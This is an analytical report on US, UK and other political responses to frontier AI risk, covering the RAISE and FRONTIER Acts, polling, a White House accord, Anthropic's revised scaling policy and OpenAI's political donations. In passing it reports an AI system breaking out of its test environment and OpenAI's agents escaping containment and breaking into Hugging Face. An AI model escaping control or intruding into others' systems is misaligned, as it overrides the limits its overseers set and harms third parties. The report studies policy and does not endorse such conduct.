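New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a frontier AI safety bill, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing much of the text with language from California's SB 53, while the bill's sponsors tried to keep the stricter parts, and technology companies and trade groups lobbied for a weaker bill. She signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it. Under the agreement, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. The sponsors kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, whereas California usually allows 15 days.

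Hochul's signing statement described the law as part of a shared standard among leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind. Companies had been asking for the same rules in every state, so her stated reason and the lobbying both supported most of the law's content, but they differed on whether to have a law at all. Hochul signed about a week after Trump's order threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal money, a risk she could have avoided by vetoing the bill.

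Her statement also reflects a belief that Congress would not act soon. That belief was reasonable in December 2025 and is a plausible reason for acting, but it can't explain why penalties fell by 90%. A wish to match California and please the industry explains that better. Comparing the successive drafts her office exchanged with the sponsors with the companies' written requests would show where each change came from.

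In both California and New York, the governor's signature became a signal to companies and Congress. By the summer of 2026, members of the House were writing a federal bill with main provisions similar to those in the two states' laws. The bill would also have overridden parts of those laws.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. The 269-page draft covered subjects ranging from research funding to teacher training. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that its most disputed part would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models. The ban would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. Obernolte and Trahan then divided the draft into separate bills, and on 23 July they introduced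 the part on catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act.

The Act would define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve the model helping with weapons, carrying out a crime or cyberattack largely unsupervised, or escaping human control. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out three levels of duty, and companies at each level would also have to meet the duties above it in this table.

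| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
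| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development | Give a licensed outside organisation continuing access to assess whether the safeguards are adequate |

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating such an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day. In exchange, Section 9 would bar states from imposing their own requirements on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, as examples of the kind of statute Section 9 was aimed at.

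The Act is hard to classify as for or against regulation because it would create federal powers that no state law could match, but would also stop states from going further in those three areas. In the report's terms it was a ceiling, until a November rewrite proposed making it a floor. Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledged that the sponsors had fixed some problems in the June draft. But it objected that state laws would lose their force immediately, while the federal system of outside assessment would take years to build, and that this preemption had no end date, whereas the draft's wider ban would have expired after three years.

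Some sponsors gave reasons related to the technology. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had moved her to support a bill, according to the legal research group LawAI. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment the same week. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, gave a political reason, saying that the Act wasn't perfect but that the country needed a bill that "can actually pass this Congress" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

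Obernolte's search for a partner suggests that he made a similar judgment. According to LawAI, he spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. Outside reconciliation, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a Republican bill that offered Democrats nothing would almost certainly have failed there. Combining new safety duties with preemption looks like an attempt to build a majority from members who wanted different things. A perception-driven account therefore explains the bargain fairly well. It is less able to explain why Trahan joined, because the only reason she is known to have given was a model's capability. Notes from the negotiations before Anthropic announced Mythos would show whether she was already moving towards a deal.

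### Polls aimed at the two sponsors

In May 2026 the Tech Oversight Project, a group that opposed the bill and campaigns against large technology companies, hired Public Policy Polling to survey voters in Trahan's and Obernolte's districts. The group's *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reported that 56% of voters in Obernolte's district and 63% in Trahan's opposed weakening laws on catastrophic risk. In Trahan's district, 58% said they would be less likely to support a candidate who favored weakening them.

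Public Policy Polling's *California CD 23 Survey Results* (2026) contains the exact question that Obernolte's constituents answered. The question described him as the author of legislation that would "weaken or water down" California laws protecting people from AI's worst dangers, "including massive loss to human life, biological weapons, and chemical weapons". Respondents could say that Congress should weaken those laws or keep them. The question did not mention that federal duties might replace the state ones.

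The interviews took place on 14 and 15 May, three weeks before the sponsors published any text, so respondents were judging the Tech Oversight Project's prediction of what the bill would contain. The 866 people in the California sample were likely voters in the June primary, though the group called them simply "likely voters" in its press release. Primary voters tend to be older and more partisan than November voters, and 35% of this sample were over 65.

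A question this one-sided would produce a majority almost anywhere, which limits what Obernolte could learn from one. Suppose it would produce a majority in 95% of districts where voters would reject the real bill, and in 80% of districts where they would accept it after hearing both sides. A legislator who initially saw a 50% chance that voters would reject the bill should then raise her estimate to only about 54%. She should also consider that a campaign group can choose not to publish an unfavorable poll.

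The less dramatic numbers are more useful to a legislator. Even after hearing about biological weapons, 29% of the California respondents were unsure whether to keep the laws. On the follow-up question, 43% said a vote to weaken "potentially life-saving AI guardrails" would make them less likely to support a candidate, but 23% said it would make no difference and 25% were unsure. Many voters in Obernolte's district were evidently undecided, and either side might still have persuaded them.

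Because an opponent's poll also tests an advertisement, Trahan could learn from it roughly how her voters would react if someone told them she was weakening protections against AI and she didn't reply. She couldn't learn how they would react to her answer that the bill would also bring outside audits and emergency powers. A poll that also gave half the sample her reply would have measured that, and Trahan's campaign had a reason to pay for one even though the Tech Oversight Project didn't.

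In Tech Oversight Project's *Trahan's Constituents Oppose Congresswoman's Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), published on 1 June, the group's director said she hoped Trahan would back away from the negotiations. A coalition letter dated 21 May, which the group had also published, urged her to reject any deal that overrode state laws. Trahan still released the draft with Obernolte three days after the poll appeared.

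Other signals were harder for her to dismiss. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that a coalition of Massachusetts groups, including Common Cause Massachusetts and local chapters of the progressive network Indivisible, wrote to her on 17 June to object. These groups have members who can choose whether to volunteer in a Democratic primary, and they take some risk in criticising a Democrat they might need later. The day before, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze. Fiefia was one of them, which made the opposition harder to describe as partisan.

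Anthropic, which develops frontier models, then sponsored another poll in Massachusetts, a survey of 1,264 registered voters conducted from 23 June to 1 July. MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models to mitigate risks* (2026) reports broad support for proposed state safety rules and a wish for Massachusetts to take the lead. Anthropic and the Tech Oversight Project disagree about a great deal, so similar results from both are somewhat better evidence than two polls from either one. But the two polls aren't fully independent, because both sponsors had an interest in showing that voters wanted state rules.

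Between June and July the sponsors narrowed the preemption from all state rules on building models to the three areas in Section 9, at least in the bill on catastrophic risk. The change came after the polls and the letters, as one would expect if the sponsors' perceptions of opinion drove it. But the sponsors had published the draft to get comments, and Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving it. Critics had also made legal arguments against the broader version that would have had force even if no voter had cared. Separating these influences would require dated drafts of Section 9 from before and after 1 June, along with Trahan's own polling and her office's log of calls.

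### The White House accord of September 2026

By September 2026, public concern and the number of serious AI incidents had both become harder to ignore, but Trump had not softened his position on binding rules. In mid-September, he rejected guardrails for AI, saying that the only one needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026).

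On 29 September Trump nonetheless signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, appoint an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for the risks, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding. It overlaps with the FRONTIER Act on outside audits but has none of the Act's penalties or emergency powers. Obernolte and Trahan issued a joint statement about the accord that week.

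If Trump had believed that the public opposed AI rules, he would have had little political reason to hold a signing ceremony for an accord on controlling AI. The accord makes more sense if he thought that people were worried about AI but that few would base their vote on whether companies were bound by law or only by a promise. The previous year's polls gave some support to that view of voters. With five weeks left before the midterm elections, an agreement that companies would sign at once was also much easier to get than an act of Congress.

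Trump's policy had stayed the same for more than a year, which explains the refusal to accept binding rules more simply than a new belief about voters does. He wanted a moratorium in 2025, his staff opposed even a Republican's safety bill in February 2026, and the March framework called for as light a national standard as possible. Throughout, he and his advisers cited competition with China as a reason.

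The perception-driven account might be needed to explain why there was an accord, since the White House had not sought one in March. But other events and motives could also explain it. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July, and some of the companies that signed had their own reasons for wanting a public commitment. The most useful missing evidence is a record of who first proposed the accord, and when. A proposal from Trump's political staff after a bad poll would support the perception-driven account, while one from his security advisers in July, or from the companies, would count against it.

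## How do AI developers read the political climate?

Companies seldom explain in detail why they have loosened a safety commitment. Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 is the best-documented case, because the company's announcement and a long personal post by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, appeared on the same day. Both accounts mention politics, but they differ on how much it mattered.

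### What Anthropic had expected from governments

In the first version of the policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to put stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, and to pause development if it couldn't do so in time. Anthropic called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, for example, is mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. The company left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined.

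Anthropic says it hoped the policy would reduce risk in four ways. The promises would force its staff to treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model. Other companies would adopt similar policies, which might later become law. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It expected the most dangerous models to need safeguards that no company could provide alone, and hoped governments would by then see the danger and help.

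The policy therefore relied on a forecast of political will. Karnofsky explains that the forecast seemed reasonable in 2023 because Geoffrey Hinton and other well-known scientists had just begun to warn the public about catastrophic risks, Britain was about to host a summit on AI safety, and the White House was about to issue an executive order on AI. Anyone who extended that trend to 2026 would have expected much more regulation than there was.

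The forecast was partly right. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish theirs. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that followed Anthropic's example. But no government required the stronger safeguards that Anthropic had expected to need help with.

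### Three obstacles

Anthropic says the old policy had become unworkable at its higher levels because the evidence of risk was ambiguous, the political climate was "anti-regulatory", and some requirements were very hard for one company to meet.

Biological risk testing is an example of what Anthropic means by ambiguous evidence. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that a model would help a novice make a weapon in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

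Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND when discussing requirements that one company can't meet alone. The report is about preventing the theft of a model's *weights*, the numbers that encode what it has learned. RAND calls its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible" and thinks that reaching it will probably take help from the national security community.

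The obstacles are connected, so it is hard to say how much the political climate contributed by itself. Officials may decline to regulate because the evidence is inconclusive, and if so, the first obstacle causes some of the hostility that Anthropic perceives. A government that did want to act could help with security and require competitors to meet the same standard. Anthropic blames the three obstacles in combination and doesn't rank them.

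### What Anthropic stopped promising

The new version keeps the existing ASL-3 protections but weakens or removes several promises about more capable models, as Williams and Freund describe.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release of models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | Promise removed |
| Protecting model weights from state-backed thieves | Anthropic's own commitment at a higher level | Recommendation for the whole industry |
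| Future safeguards | Set for two levels beyond current models | Set only for the next level |
| Models that could automate an entry-level AI researcher's work | Anthropic would make the case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level | Threshold replaced by a much higher one, with a similar case now recommended for the industry |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals |

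Earlier versions already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in some circumstances. The first allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second allowed it if a competitor was about to reach one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, but Anthropic would then have had to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors did less, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

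Competition is another explanation for the rewrite. The news site Semafor reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Politics and competition are hard to separate here, since a law would have bound the competitors too. But as long as no law had passed, Kaplan's reason would apply even if every member of Congress privately favored regulation.

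### Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky agrees that the designers of these policies expected too much of politicians. He helped METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, develop the idea in 2023, and now thinks METR's first description of it overestimated how willing policymakers would be to treat AI as dangerous until proven safe.

But he denies that a recent discovery about politics caused the revision. He says that the poor prospects for regulation had been clear for some time by February 2026, and that the change was mainly meant to fix flaws in the policy's design.

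One flaw in the old policy was that it gave Anthropic a reason to underestimate its models. If staff declared that a model had crossed the next threshold, the company might have to pause for years, because Karnofsky saw no quick way to secure it against state-backed thieves. Staff were under great pressure to conclude that it hadn't. Karnofsky says he felt that pressure, though he doesn't think they made any unreasonable decisions.

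Another flaw was that the higher goals were too remote to guide anyone's work. Stopping people from tricking models into helping with weapons had been a difficult but achievable goal, and it got many departments to cooperate on something they might otherwise have neglected. For ASL-4, the only options seemed to be long shots and ordinary security improvements that would not meet the standard.

The dates support him. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, three months before the House passed the moratorium on state AI laws. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says staff could see early discussion of something similar that January. The Senate's 99–1 vote, the second attempt at a moratorium, and Trump's order against state laws all came later, so they can't have prompted the work. Earlier events, including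 Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and Trump's election, could have.

Karnofsky's account suggests that Anthropic's beliefs about politics may explain some of its policy changes, but not all of them. He accepts that the situation might be different with strong, broad support for treating AI like nuclear power. If Anthropic had expected governments to impose strict security on every developer, it would have had much less reason to turn its own security commitment into a recommendation. But he opposes committing a company to pause alone under conditions set years in advance, and the pressure to underestimate models would have existed in a friendlier climate too. Beliefs about politics therefore explain the weaker security commitment better than they explain the new Risk Reports.

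They also do little to explain the timing. A belief Anthropic had held for a year or more could have helped cause the decision, but something else must explain why the company acted in February 2026. It may have acted because the thresholds were getting close. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next ones within two years. Or an internal process may have taken a year to finish. Thomas says that drafts had been widely visible to staff for at least three months, and according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, chief executive Dario Amodei and the board approved the final policy unanimously.

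Karnofsky is not neutral. He is married to Anthropic's president, and saying the company fixed the design is more flattering than saying it gave up. But the political climate would have been a convenient excuse, since blaming it faults nobody at the company, and he said it was not the main cause. That statement is therefore more credible than his praise for the new policy. Other employees gave politics more weight. Sam Bowman, also quoted by thezvi, wrote that Anthropic had "misjudged what the environment would look like at this point".

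### Was the climate really hostile?

Anthropic's complaint was about the federal government, so polls of voters can't refute it. Federal officials' actions up to 24 February 2026 are a fairer test. By that date, Trump had signed his order against state AI laws, the White House had just called Utah's safety bill unfixable, and Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models.

Congress had also refused twice to stop the states from regulating AI. So although Congress wrote no safety rules of its own, "anti-regulatory" describes the White House better. Anthropic's list of three obstacles refers to the political climate without the word "federal", which is too broad because the same announcement counts the new laws in California and New York among the policy's successes.

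Still, a more precise description might not have changed Anthropic's decision. The state laws don't help a developer protect its model from a foreign intelligence service, and they don't require competitors to protect theirs, so Anthropic could still have concluded that the help it once hoped for was not coming.

The climate changed somewhat within five months, when members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic may still have been right in February, since it was describing the situation at the time and the bill was far from becoming law. But the change shows the risk of basing a lasting policy on a political mood. The new RSP partly addresses this risk, because a law that forced competitors to adopt stronger safeguards would meet one of Anthropic's conditions for strengthening its own.

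Karnofsky says that, in his experience, officials in policy discussions care enormously about whether companies can adopt a safety practice without slowing the industry. This is direct evidence of legislative will and more relevant to Anthropic's claim than a poll. But it reflects the views of officials who talk to AI companies, and they may have been telling a company what they thought it could accept.

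### The case that politics was a pretext

Many critics accept Anthropic's description of the political climate in Washington but object to how the company used it. Their first complaint is that Anthropic broke a promise. After the original policy came out, a critic said it did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear and pointed to a commitment in bold type. Oliver Habryka, another critic, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. thezvi argues that people chose jobs and decided whether to support Anthropic partly on that understanding, and that they should have been told if the promise had always depended on a favorable political climate.

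Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and the escape clause was public. But the clause depended on what competitors did, not on whether politicians favored regulation. Thomas concedes that he and other employees presented the commitments as more rigid than they were, and that this deserves criticism.

A second complaint is that Anthropic helped create the political climate it blames. I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter whom thezvi quotes, argues that Amodei had spent years telling readers that a pause was not worth considering. If so, it is circular for the company to cite the lack of support for slowing down as a reason not to slow down. Williams and Freund argue more mildly that if only regulation can stop competitors from undercutting a careful company, Anthropic should have been campaigning for it harder than it appeared to be.

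Karnofsky replies that a company that paused alone would look alarmist, because it could not yet prove that the danger was high, and would make it easier for its rivals to raise money and hire. He adds that a company with a good chance of winning a race is better placed to propose a draw than one that has dropped out. This is a reasonable argument against pausing alone, but it doesn't address McInnis's complaint about what the company's leaders had said. The leaders could have kept developing models while arguing more strongly for rules that would slow everyone down.

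Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to view it more favorably, because they think it is better for a company to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it won't honor. thezvi also welcomes the honesty but insists that Anthropic still be held to account. Neither analysis shows that Anthropic's leaders doubted what they said about the political climate. The critics' best evidence concerns what people were told in 2023 and 2024, so it bears more on whether the company can be trusted than on what it believed about politics in 2026.

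### Can a company treat the climate as external?

Anthropic treats the political climate as something it can partly influence. It hopes that publishing the gaps between its own safeguards and those it thinks the industry needs will raise public awareness and lead to better policy. Its Roadmap includes a plan to propose regulations that become stricter as risks increase. The company later sponsored a poll in Massachusetts that found support for state rules, and Public First Action, a political group aligned with Anthropic, spent money in the midterm campaign. If legislators become friendlier to regulation, Anthropic will find it hard to tell how much of the change came from voters and how much from its own efforts.

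A company can also change the political climate through its safety policy alone. Karnofsky observes that governments find it much easier to require what developers already do. As thezvi points out, Karnofsky's own argument implies that a law requiring protection against state-backed thieves became less likely when Anthropic stopped promising that protection. Williams and Freund add that other companies, many of which modeled their policies on Anthropic's, may use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Legislators who ask what is feasible would then find a lower standard across the industry.

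The change is itself a signal to regulators. According to Karnofsky, they could conclude that companies' statements about safety are empty talk, or that safety can't be left to companies, which would be a reason to regulate. He thinks both conclusions are largely true and doesn't predict which one officials will draw.

Google and Meta have also influenced the political climate. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each suggested that no company could slow development alone without regulators' involvement. Yet Google had opposed SB 1047, as had Meta. Google may sincerely want a different bill, but its lobbying is part of the reason for the lack of regulation that its AI lab describes as a constraint. Meta's support for the moratorium was a more direct attempt to keep state rules from taking effect.

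### Brockman's $25 million

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, openly tried to change the political climate. He and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). When the group launched, Fortune (2025) reported that it and its affiliates planned to spend $100 million supporting AI-friendly politicians in both parties. Brockman and his wife Anna gave Leading the Future $25 million and pledged another $25 million for 2026. They also gave $25 million to a super PAC supporting Trump.

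Brockman told Wired in February 2026 that he was spending more on politics because public opinion was turning against AI, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE* (2026). Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics* quotes him praising a few politicians who supported the technology "despite realizing it's not the most popular thing".

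Brockman had evidently noticed which way public opinion was moving, and he responded by supporting politicians willing to resist it. Showing him another poll might have made him donate more. Company leaders who understand public opinion therefore don't always do what the public wants. But the interview was about AI in general, and Brockman could have known that people were worried about the technology and still have underestimated support for particular safety rules.

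The case also shows why it helps to distinguish three kinds of evidence. Brockman's statement to an interviewer that opinion was turning against AI is a claim that polls can check. A Leading the Future advertisement is meant to change how people think or vote, so it is weak evidence of what its funders believe the public already thinks. A message to colleagues is better evidence of a private belief, though an executive writing to hundreds of employees knows that one of them may leak it. Anthropic's announcement described the political climate but was also part of an effort to change it, so its account of Washington needed checking against other records.

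### What OpenAI's employees did

Some OpenAI employees were reportedly uncomfortable with the donations by February. In May, they pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, to clarify its relationship with Leading the Future, an employee told Transformer (*OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). That same month, OpenAI spokespeople told two news outlets that the company and the group were separate, according to quotes in the newsletter Obsolete.

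On 1 June OpenAI made the point at greater length in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). It said that it had given no money to super PACs, did not direct Leading the Future and had no view into its operations, and that employees who gave money were acting for themselves. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed staff a preview that day, according to Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026). The preview and the meeting in May suggest that employees were one of the statement's main audiences. One of them, the researcher Jason Wolfe, welcomed it and said that he disliked much of what he had heard about the super PAC. The Tech Oversight Project, an outside critic, called the claim of separation a lie because OpenAI's president had helped found Leading the Future and had supplied about a third of its money.

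Some employees also paid to oppose it. Wolfe and two other researchers, Gabriel Wu and Julie Steele, each gave $5,000 to Guardrails, a rival political group, according to the Center for Political Accountability (2026). People who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to the candidates Bores, Wiener and Rutinel. These sums were tiny next to the nearly $76 million that Leading the Future had raised by the end of June. But Brockman, the company's president, could learn more about how strongly his staff felt from these donations than from an anonymous complaint, because the donors spent their own money and publicly opposed a cause he supported.

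In late September, The New York Times obtained an internal message in which Brockman wrote that Leading the Future "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction "for people here". Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* quotes him as saying that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that the couple had backed out of a plan to donate a second $25 million, which would have added about a third to what the group had raised by June.

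### Whose pressure was it?

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, credited the public campaign against the super PAC, saying, "The pressure is working." Lovely's article credits employees. Leaked Slack messages show OpenAI researchers and engineers angry about the donations, according to a summary in the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك"* (2026). The employees warned that the donations were damaging the company's reputation and could drive talented people to competitors such as Anthropic.

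Employees were probably the immediate cause. Brockman mentioned the "people here" in his message. Skilled researchers are also hard to replace and can quickly find work at a rival, so he had a business reason to listen to them even if he thought voters would soon forget the donation. He had kept his pledge to Leading the Future for months after an online campaign began in February urging users to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions over his support for Trump.

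Employees had also been complaining for months before Brockman changed course, so the timing is less decisive than it looks. Public disapproval may have reached him through his staff, since employees who worry about the company's reputation are worrying partly about what the public thinks. His phrase "keeps reflecting on the company" fits either source of pressure. Data on cancelled subscriptions, resignations and declined job offers from August and September would help separate the two, particularly if he mentioned only one of these in his private messages.

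Neither explanation requires Brockman to have changed his mind about AI policy or voters. He could still have believed that the politicians he supported were right, but decided that another donation would cause too much trouble at work. Casar was probably right to claim some effect on OpenAI's reputation, but the reversal is weak evidence that a leading developer had come to see regulation as popular.

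### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Until then, legislators who warned about losing control of AI had mostly relied on forecasts and laboratory tests. They could now cite a real attack with a named victim, for which OpenAI had admitted responsibility.

OpenAI's executives called more often for federal safety rules in the months that followed. Brockman also signed the White House's voluntary accord. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) contrasted this with his donation to a group opposed to rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, formed to counter Leading the Future, told Reuters that some industry leaders insincerely voice support for regulation "because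 they realize where public opinion is".

Blaettler, a political opponent, bases the explanation on how executives perceived the political climate. This is plausible, but the same events would also be consistent with executives becoming more worried about their own models after July. The incident changed the evidence of danger and the politics at the same time, so the order of events can't show which influenced the executives. Commercial motives are also possible. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and one national law might suit it better than different rules in many states.

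OpenAI's position had also changed less than the contrast with the donation suggests. In its June statement, before the incident, the company already supported "thoughtful regulation", rigorous testing of powerful systems and strong safety standards. Brockman had written in 2025 that being pro-AI did not mean being anti-regulation. Leading the Future's spokesperson says the group wants a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework". A general call for federal rules therefore doesn't show whether a company wants strict limits or mainly wants to override state laws.

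Support for a specific bill would reveal more about a company's position than general support for regulation, because a bill has to specify who may inspect a model, how large the fines are and whether it overrides state laws. A company that publicly backed outside assessment with heavy penalties, and agreed that states could go further, would be accepting constraints that an executive merely responding to polls would want to avoid. Even insincere support for regulation somewhat weakens a company's lobbying position, because a legislator who writes a strict bill can quote the company's statements when its lobbyists ask for changes.

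## How do governments outside the United States read opinion, and what do consultations tell them?

Governments can ask the whole country for its views in writing, which companies and individual legislators can rarely do. In a public consultation, a ministry or agency publishes a proposal or a set of questions and invites anyone to reply by a deadline. Officials read the replies and often publish a summary with their decision. In the United States, a 1946 law requires agencies to invite comments before most new regulations take effect.

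People choose whether to reply to a consultation, just as they choose whether to call a congressional office, so even ten thousand replies can misrepresent the public. To reply, a person has to hear about the consultation, understand the document and find time to write, while a trade association pays staff to do this.

Consultations are mainly useful for finding out what officials have missed, rather than for measuring opinion. One engineer who shows that a proposed safety test can't work should count for more than a thousand people who say they like the idea. The number of replies on each side becomes misleading when a government or a campaign group reports it as if it were a poll result.

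### Three governments ask for comments on AI

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared consultations on AI in the United States, Australia and Colombia. They asked how each government reached out, what it gave people to read, whether it tried to reach a broad cross-section of the country, who replied, and whether it showed that it had used the replies.

| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
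|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI models that anyone can download | Safe and responsible AI | A national plan for adopting AI |
| Open for comment | 20 Feb–27 March 2024 | 1 June–4 August 2023 | 29 Jan–6 Feb 2024 |
| Submissions | 326 | 510 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Individuals, 36% of the 447 published | Academics, 58% |
| What the government did next | Mentioned the comments in its report without showing their effect | Published a response linking comments to planned measures | Published the final plan six days later, with the same structure |

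Far fewer than 1% of citizens took part in any of these consultations. There was about one submission for every million Americans, one for every 700,000 Colombians and one for every 52,000 Australians.

Aaronson and Moreno attribute much of this to weak outreach. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) announced its call in speeches at Washington think tanks and in the Federal Register. It asked 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia released its draft two days before comments opened and didn't attach it to the call, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. Australia did more outreach, holding a virtual town hall for 345 people and a series of roundtables. While its consultation was open, an official inquiry also reported on an unlawful automated system for reclaiming welfare payments, which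 may have made Australians more willing to comment.

The American figure of 74% could easily mislead an official, because the 241 individuals it counts weren't a cross-section of the public. The subject was whether to restrict downloadable models, and people who build things with open models had more reason to write than people who had never heard of them. The 81 individuals who stayed anonymous argued strongly for keeping such models open, and some gave their profession, such as systems engineer. George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025), a press release about the research, says that most submissions came from academics, firms and policy insiders, which doesn't match the study's own American table.

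Aaronson and Moreno judged the governments on a scale that runs from informing the public to letting it decide. They concluded that all three had informed, consulted and acknowledged people, but that none had been responsive. That seems harsh for Australia, whose government set up a temporary expert group partly in response to submissions and named some of the people and companies whose suggestions it had considered. It is unclear whether the United States was responsive. NTIA's report advised against restricting open models for the time being, as many commenters had wanted, but the agency might have reached that view without them.

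The study also makes two complaints that are in tension. If the replies came from an unrepresentative few, a government that changed its policy to match the majority of them would be serving that few. It should instead answer their arguments. Colombia's science ministry told the researchers that its technical team had carefully analysed every contribution, but much better evidence of this would have been an account of which suggestions it accepted and why it refused the rest.

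### Britain's missing frontier AI bill

In the July 2024 King's Speech, which set out the government's plans for the coming session of Parliament, Britain's new Labour government said it would seek a law to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*, an opinion piece by a campaigner for AI legislation, says people expected a draft bill by the end of 2024 and a consultation in late 2025. Neither had appeared by the spring of 2026. The next King's Speech, on 13 May, also left out a standalone AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*).

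British surveys don't explain the government's delay in regulating AI. Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, a Romanian news report, says that 88% of people surveyed by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes wanted the government to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed serious risks. The figure probably overstates support for any particular bill, since few people would want a seriously dangerous product to stay on sale, but it gave ministers no reason to think a frontier bill would be unpopular.

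The same report gives a different reason for the delay. Ministers had planned a short bill requiring companies to submit their models to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing, but postponed it to stay in line with the Trump administration and to avoid discouraging investment in AI. They could have made that choice even if they knew what voters thought. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, hoped to introduce a broader bill later that would also cover copyright.

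#### What ministers said they were responding to

In the first half of 2026, UK ministers mostly talked about growth and existing law. In a written answer in January, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, said the government did not speculate about future legislation and that a range of existing rules applied to AI. On 4 June, a minister told the House of Lords that regulation had to enable innovation as well as protect people, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026). When peers asked about AI legislation again in July, the government pointed to a bill on regulation for growth.

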